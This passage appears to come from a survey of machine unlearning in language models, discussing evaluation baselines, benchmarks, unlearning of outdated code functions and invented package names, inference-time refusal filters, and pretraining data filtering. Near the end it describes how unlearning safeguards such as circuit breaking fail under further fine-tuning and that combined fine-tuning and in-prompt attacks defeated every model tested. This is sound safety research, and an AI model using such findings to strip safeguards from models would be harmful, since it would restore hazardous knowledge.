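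The ranking suggests that a better match reduces the damage, but in the main experiment, under gradient ascent, TOFU's own perfectly matched forget set did the most damage. It left retained answers with a probability of 0.33, compared with 0.37 for the RWKU-style set and 0.62 for CONFS. TOFU's set also caused the most forgetting, so the amount removed probably matters as much as the match. The controlled test is better evidence that mismatch adds damage, and TOFU's design excludes that damage.

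### Missing reference models

Researchers seldom have a version of a large model retrained without the data to be forgotten, so they can't tell how much of a drop in accuracy would have occurred without that data anyway. In the original WMDP experiment, RMU cut Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%. A model trained without the hazardous papers would probably have lost some of that accuracy too, but nobody has measured how much.

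Evaluations usually compare the unlearned model with the original rather than with a model retrained without the forgotten data. This counts losses that retraining would also cause as damage, but it hides damage when retraining would have improved the model, as in MUSE's Harry Potter test. TOFU provides a retrained model, but uses it to judge forgetting and reports utility scores without comparing them to that model's.

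Thaker and colleagues recommend tests in which the model first learns the target material in a short round of additional training, because repeating that round without the forget set takes little compute. But knowledge added this way is unusually easy to remove. Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks that two models had already learned with invented ones added through further training. Under NPO, most of the added knowledge disappeared in the first pass through the data, while the older knowledge faded much more slowly. A developer who kept a copy of the model from before the additional training could even go back to it without losing any of the older knowledge. Six of the eight image benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed rely on added knowledge, so low costs on those benchmarks may not carry over to what a model learned in its original training.

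Published results can also overstate the benefit of unlearning. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found that information can remain inside a model after it disappears from the answers. When it does, the damage per fact actually removed is higher than reported.

### Small models, English text and shared settings

Most of the studies cited here used open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a few used models with up to 34 billion. Commercial systems, which many deletion requests would concern, are generally much larger. Unlearning might damage them less, but it isn't safe to assume so. In the Enron experiments, Chen and colleagues found that most methods did little harm to Llama-3.2's general ability but severely damaged GPT-2-Large, an older and smaller model. They suggest that newer designs may hold up better. But under RMU, the 14-billion-parameter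 reasoning model lost more mathematical ability than the 8-billion-parameter one.

Nearly all the tests are in English. *FAME* (2025), which introduces a multilingual benchmark, reports that the earlier benchmarks it reviewed use English only. *Unlearning in LLMs* finds that forgetting in one language generally doesn't carry over to others, and that nobody has systematically measured over-forgetting across languages. SUITE includes some forget questions in French and Spanish, but its retention questions don't test whether the model still answers well in those languages. A developer who unlearns with English data therefore has little evidence about how the model then behaves in Hindi or Portuguese.

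Many comparisons also give every method the same training settings. Chew and colleagues found this in five of the eight image benchmarks, and showed that the choice of a shared learning rate could reverse the ranking of two methods. Kim and colleagues used one learning rate for all their text experiments and otherwise kept each benchmark's defaults. If the settings suit a method badly, a study may report that it causes more damage than it would with better settings, or that it causes little damage because the model hardly forgot anything.

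### The case for fixed benchmarks

When everyone uses the same fixed benchmark, a difference between two published scores is more likely to come from the methods. *Unlearning in LLMs* values TOFU for this reason, and notes that invented data lets researchers repeat each other's experiments and control exactly what a model should forget. Xu and colleagues also credit predefined tests with stronger control. Tests that a language model generates can be broader, but it's hard to verify that they match the intended target.

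Adaptive tests such as Ko and colleagues' require a separate search for each unlearned model, which takes time and computing power. Each search also produces a different set of questions, so if one model fails 90% of its questions and another fails 80% of its own, the first is not necessarily more damaged.

Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, warned that testing on it alone could give "a false sense of model safety", and Maini and colleagues, who created TOFU, acknowledged that it leaves out some kinds of unlearning. Thaker and colleagues found that many papers ignored such warnings, and cited four that judged unlearning on WMDP alone. The way researchers use the benchmarks is therefore partly to blame.

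This is a good defence of fixed questions, but not of reusing the training questions or asking everything in one format. Thaker and colleagues recommend adding several formats and holding back a set of questions, including some in formats that developers haven't seen. Neither change would make scores harder to compare.

SUITE shows that much of this is practical. Its questions are fixed, but its retention test shares no questions with the training data, and some topics appear only in the test. Peleg and colleagues fixed the number of topics and questions to make evaluation systematic, and say that a developer with a single model could adapt the topics and questions to that model. They tuned every method's settings on the Challenger disaster, which is also one of the four topics in their final comparison, so some of SUITE's scores may be slightly too favourable.

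## What an unlearned model should be compared with

Even a good test gives only a score, and a score is a cost or a benefit only by comparison with some other model. Four comparisons are useful, and they answer different questions:

- The *original model* gives the total change.
- The *retrained reference*, trained without the forget set, gives the change that deletion would have caused anyway.
- A *retain-only model* is the original after the same training on the retain set, but with the forgetting term switched off. It separates the effect of forgetting from the effect of extra training.
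- *Another way of reaching the same goal*, such as a filter on the answers, tells a developer whether unlearning was worth its cost.

Let U be any score, θ₀ the original model, θ_u the unlearned one and θ_c the retain-only one. The change that most papers report is then a sum of two parts:

$$U(\theta_u)-U(\theta_0)=\underbrace{U(\theta_u)-U(\theta_c)}_{\text{forgetting}}+\underbrace{U(\theta_c)-U(\theta_0)}_{\text{extra training}}$$

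If the extra training raises the score by more than forgetting lowers it, unlearning seems to improve the model.

### A gain in truthfulness

This probably happened in the study of knowledge holes by Ko and colleagues. After LLMU removed harmful answers from Mistral-7B, the model's TruthfulQA score rose from 0.560 to 0.607, probably because TruthfulQA was also the retain set, as Ko and colleagues note. In the same run, the model's MT-Bench score fell, and its score on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, dropped from 0.799 to 0.692.

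Their main results compare each model only with its original. Comparing it with a retain-only model would have shown whether forgetting raised or lowered truthfulness. If the retain-only model had scored 0.620, for example, forgetting would have lowered truthfulness by 0.013, despite the apparent gain of 0.047 over the original.

RMU is a rough substitute for this control because its retain set was Wikipedia text. Its TruthfulQA score stayed at 0.553, but RMU also used a different starting model and forget set. The gain from gradient ascent with a KL term is harder to explain, because a KL term doesn't teach the model the correct answers. The score rose to 0.581, a gain of about 17 of the 817 questions, so some of it may be chance.

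### Unlearning outdated code

Unlearning is sometimes meant to improve the model. Code models learn from old programs, so they suggest functions that a library's developers have since replaced. In PyTorch, for example, `torch.linalg.norm` has replaced `torch.norm`. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tried to remove outdated functions from three small code models.

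The examples were built from 145 pairs of old and new functions in eight Python libraries. The model wrote five continuations for each piece of unfinished code, and examples were kept only if at least one continuation used the old function. For each example, the retain set held one of the same continuations that used the model's most frequent alternative to the old function.

The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. "Old" and "new" are the shares of continuations that use each function. Similarity measures how closely the model's continuations of unrelated code match the original model's, and HumanEval is a general programming test. AdaLoRA-L is a model-editing method that trains the model to write the new function.

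| Method | Old | New | Similarity on unrelated code | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5% | 19.6% | – | 51.8% |
| Gradient difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 96% | 51.2% |
| NPO | 13.1% | 27.4% | 93% | 53.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1% | 3.9% | 55% | 42.7% |
| Training on random labels | 0.03% | 0.07% | 16% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.8% | 88.0% | 44% | 4.3% |

Gradient difference did what a developer would want, and it worked about equally well on code that Liu and colleagues had held back from training. Gradient ascent removed the old functions, but it also removed most uses of the new ones and lowered general coding ability by nine points. Training on random labels destroyed the model's ability to program.

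Some increase in new functions would follow from suppressing the old ones, because the model has to write something else. If the old function's share falls from *o* to *o′* and everything else keeps its relative frequency, the new function's share *n* becomes

$$n'=n\,\frac{1-o'}{1-o}$$

For NPO this predicts 25.6%, close to the actual 27.4%. For gradient difference it predicts 27.9%, about seven points below the actual figure. The excess probably comes from the retain set, because some of its continuations contain the new function. A retain-only model would test this. That model might also use the old functions less, because it would have trained on alternatives to them in the same contexts.

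The large gain is also specific to Qwen. On the other two models, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder, gradient difference raised the use of new functions by only 1.4 and 3.4 points, less than the formula predicts.

Liu and colleagues' main comparison includes the original model and an alternative, AdaLoRA-L, but neither a retain-only model nor a retrained one. A retrained model would be a poor standard here. Leaving out every file that uses an old function would also remove a lot of good code, and the retrained model would be less help to someone maintaining an old program. If the library's developers replaced the function after the original model's training data ended, the retrained model would know neither version. Liu and colleagues found functions replaced after that point considerably harder to unlearn.

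One of their measures also needs a baseline for random variation. After unlearning with gradient difference, Qwen's five new continuations contained 37% of the other functions that appeared in its original five. Some of the missing 63% must be due to random variation, because even the original model would write different code on a second attempt. Liu and colleagues do not report how much.

### Unlearning invented package names

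Code models also recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of these invented names and wait for someone to follow the recommendation. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to suppress these names in two DeepSeek-Coder models.

The method has the model recommend packages for 20 programming tasks and checks each name against PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. It then applies an NPO penalty to the invented names and ordinary training to the real names and the surrounding text. When a task stops producing invented names, the model rewords the task and the process continues.

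The coding average in the table covers four sets of programming problems. "No forgetting term" is a version without the penalty on invented names.

| Model and method | Invented names | Coding average |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| No forgetting term | 12.1% | 68.1% |
| Full method | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| 16B, original | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 13.8% | 77.4% |
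| No forgetting term | 24.1% | 64.0% |
| Full method | 6.1% | 73.2% |

The version without a forgetting term is close to a retain-only model, but not identical, because each version trains on its own changing output. On the 7B model, it achieved about half the reduction in invented names and most of the small gain in coding, so the coding gain was not mainly due to forgetting. That gain was also uneven, with the score on one of the four test sets falling from 65.1% to 62.2%.

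The 16B model's loss of coding ability is more likely to come from repeated training on its own output, which can degrade a model by itself, than from the unlearning signal. The full method lowered the coding average by about four points, but the control, which had no forgetting term, lowered it by more than 13. Spracklen and colleagues instead suggest that this model suffers more because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, which scatters the unlearning signal. Gradient ascent halved the rate of invented names on this model with no loss of coding ability, so a developer might reasonably prefer it.

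Spracklen and colleagues say that the change is largely confined to package recommendations. On the 7B model, the KL divergence from the original was 1.42 for those recommendations and 0.08 for code, but 0.99 for general instructions. They did not test whether answers to general instructions got worse.

The 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training tasks, which the researchers had chosen because the original model invented names in response. The reduction may therefore be smaller on new tasks.

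There is no retrained model to compare with in this case, because the invented package names did not come from particular documents. The obvious alternative is a program that checks each answer against the same PyPI list and blocks every name the test counts as invented, without changing the model. Spracklen and colleagues object that this delays every answer and that a second attempt may contain another invented name, but they did not measure either problem. Their method has an advantage when someone runs the model without a checker. Neither approach stops an attacker who has already registered an invented name, and the training would make the model recommend that name more often.

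### Blocking answers without changing the model

*ICCU* describes a filter that could replace a deletion update. A program groups the forget set by topic, and a language model writes a refusal rule for each group. The program then measures how far each incoming question is in meaning from the nearest groups. It lets distant questions through, and a language model checks the others against the relevant rules.

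After requests to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, computer security and chemistry, the filter cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79.6% to 27.1%. Its MMLU score fell only from 74.7% to 73.1%, whereas RMU lowered it to 59.9% and NPO to 25.1%. The comparison may overstate the filter's advantage. On Llama-3-8B, RMU reduced MMLU to 26.4%, far lower than in most other studies, perhaps because of its settings or because it handled three requests in a row.

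The filter's main remaining drawback is needless refusals. On Llama-3-8B, it wrongly refused about 3% of MMLU questions, compared with 5% using the distance check alone and 27% when the language model judged every question. MMLU has few questions close to the forbidden topics, so the refusal rate could be much higher for a biology student. With both checks, the filter took 45 milliseconds per MMLU question and 146 per hazardous biology question.

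Other filters check the answer instead of the question. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, use a second model, the verifier, to score each draft. If the score V is below a threshold λ, the first model gets the verifier's reasons and tries again. To limit the number of attempts, the researchers count how many attempts T_i each of *m* sample questions needs, and set the limit at

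$$T_\alpha=\mathrm{Quantile}\left(\{T_i\};\ \frac{\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{m+1}\right)$$

If new questions resemble the samples, an answer *y* then passes the verifier with probability

$$P\big(V(y)\ge\lambda\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

With α set to 0.1, the guarantee allows one answer in ten to fail. In practice, between 80.7% and 96.4% of answers passed, depending on the model and the subject. If the verifier is wrong with probability ε, the guarantee drops to 1 − α − ε.

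The method barely affects answers on other subjects, but it takes time. Average latency was 1.115 seconds when no questions concerned the target, 2.420 seconds when 5% did, and 3.725 seconds when 10% did. These figures fit a straight line, where *f* is the share of questions about the target:

$$\text{latency}=1.115+26.1f$$

A person who asks about the target waits about 27 seconds, while everyone else sees no change. The starting figure of 1.115 seconds is for the method itself, so it may already include the time to check an ordinary answer.

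The choice of baseline also affects how effective this method seems at removing knowledge. It lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 55.8% to 19.1%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider this a better result than RMU's reduction from 63.7% to 31.2% on Zephyr-7B. But 19.1% is below the score expected from guessing, so the system either refused some questions or used retained knowledge to avoid correct answers.

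Like REDaCT, both filters leave all the targeted knowledge in the weights, so they protect only a model that the developer hosts. They can be enough for a company that wants its chatbot to stop repeating something, and the company can easily reverse a mistake, but they don't delete data.

### Leaving the data out of training

Developers can avoid unlearning by removing the unwanted material before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their strongest filter discarded any document with at least two blocklisted terms, which removed about 8% of the main training data. They trained every model on the same amount of text, repeating some of the remaining text to replace what they had removed.

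The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities. These models are in effect a retrained reference for hazardous biology. Their results suggest that when unlearning damages a model's general ability, the absence of the hazardous data does not explain the loss.

O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that works like RR. Both did little harm to general ability, so filtering's main advantage is durability. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Circuit breaking soon failed even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text.

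A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt, whereas the models with circuit breaking resisted answering. Using both methods gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attack that combined further training with hazardous information in the prompt.

Filtering itself takes little computation. A two-stage version, in which a small classifier reviews the documents that the blocklist flags, used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The main drawback is that the developer must train a new model, so filtering can't fulfil a deletion request that arrives later. It also discards harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents with a precision of 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The paper proposes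 confining the unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training and then removing those parameters, a method it finds less sensitive to labelling errors.

Removing individual tokens from training data discards less useful text than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to biology. It was also far more effective on their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to match the token-filtered model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 to match a document-filtered one. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

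The filtered model's written answers to medical questions were also about four times less coherent than the unfiltered model's. Some incoherence on a forgotten topic may therefore be expected under the retraining standard, at least when the topic is broad and the model is small. Incoherence on other subjects can't be justified this way, since the filtered model showed no major decline on general instructions.

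Research on preventing unwanted abilities has begun to include such comparisons. *DETER* (2026) tests whether the excluded data can make a model harder to retrain on the unwanted subject. It uses filtering as its main baseline and also compares its method with RMU applied after training.

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers already do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had said so publicly, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who work at Google, write that a few problems "prevent the deployment" of existing unlearning techniques: damage to unrelated abilities, the need for the exact training data, and the difficulty of handling further requests. They are giving their view of the field, not describing the methods Google uses in its released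 models.
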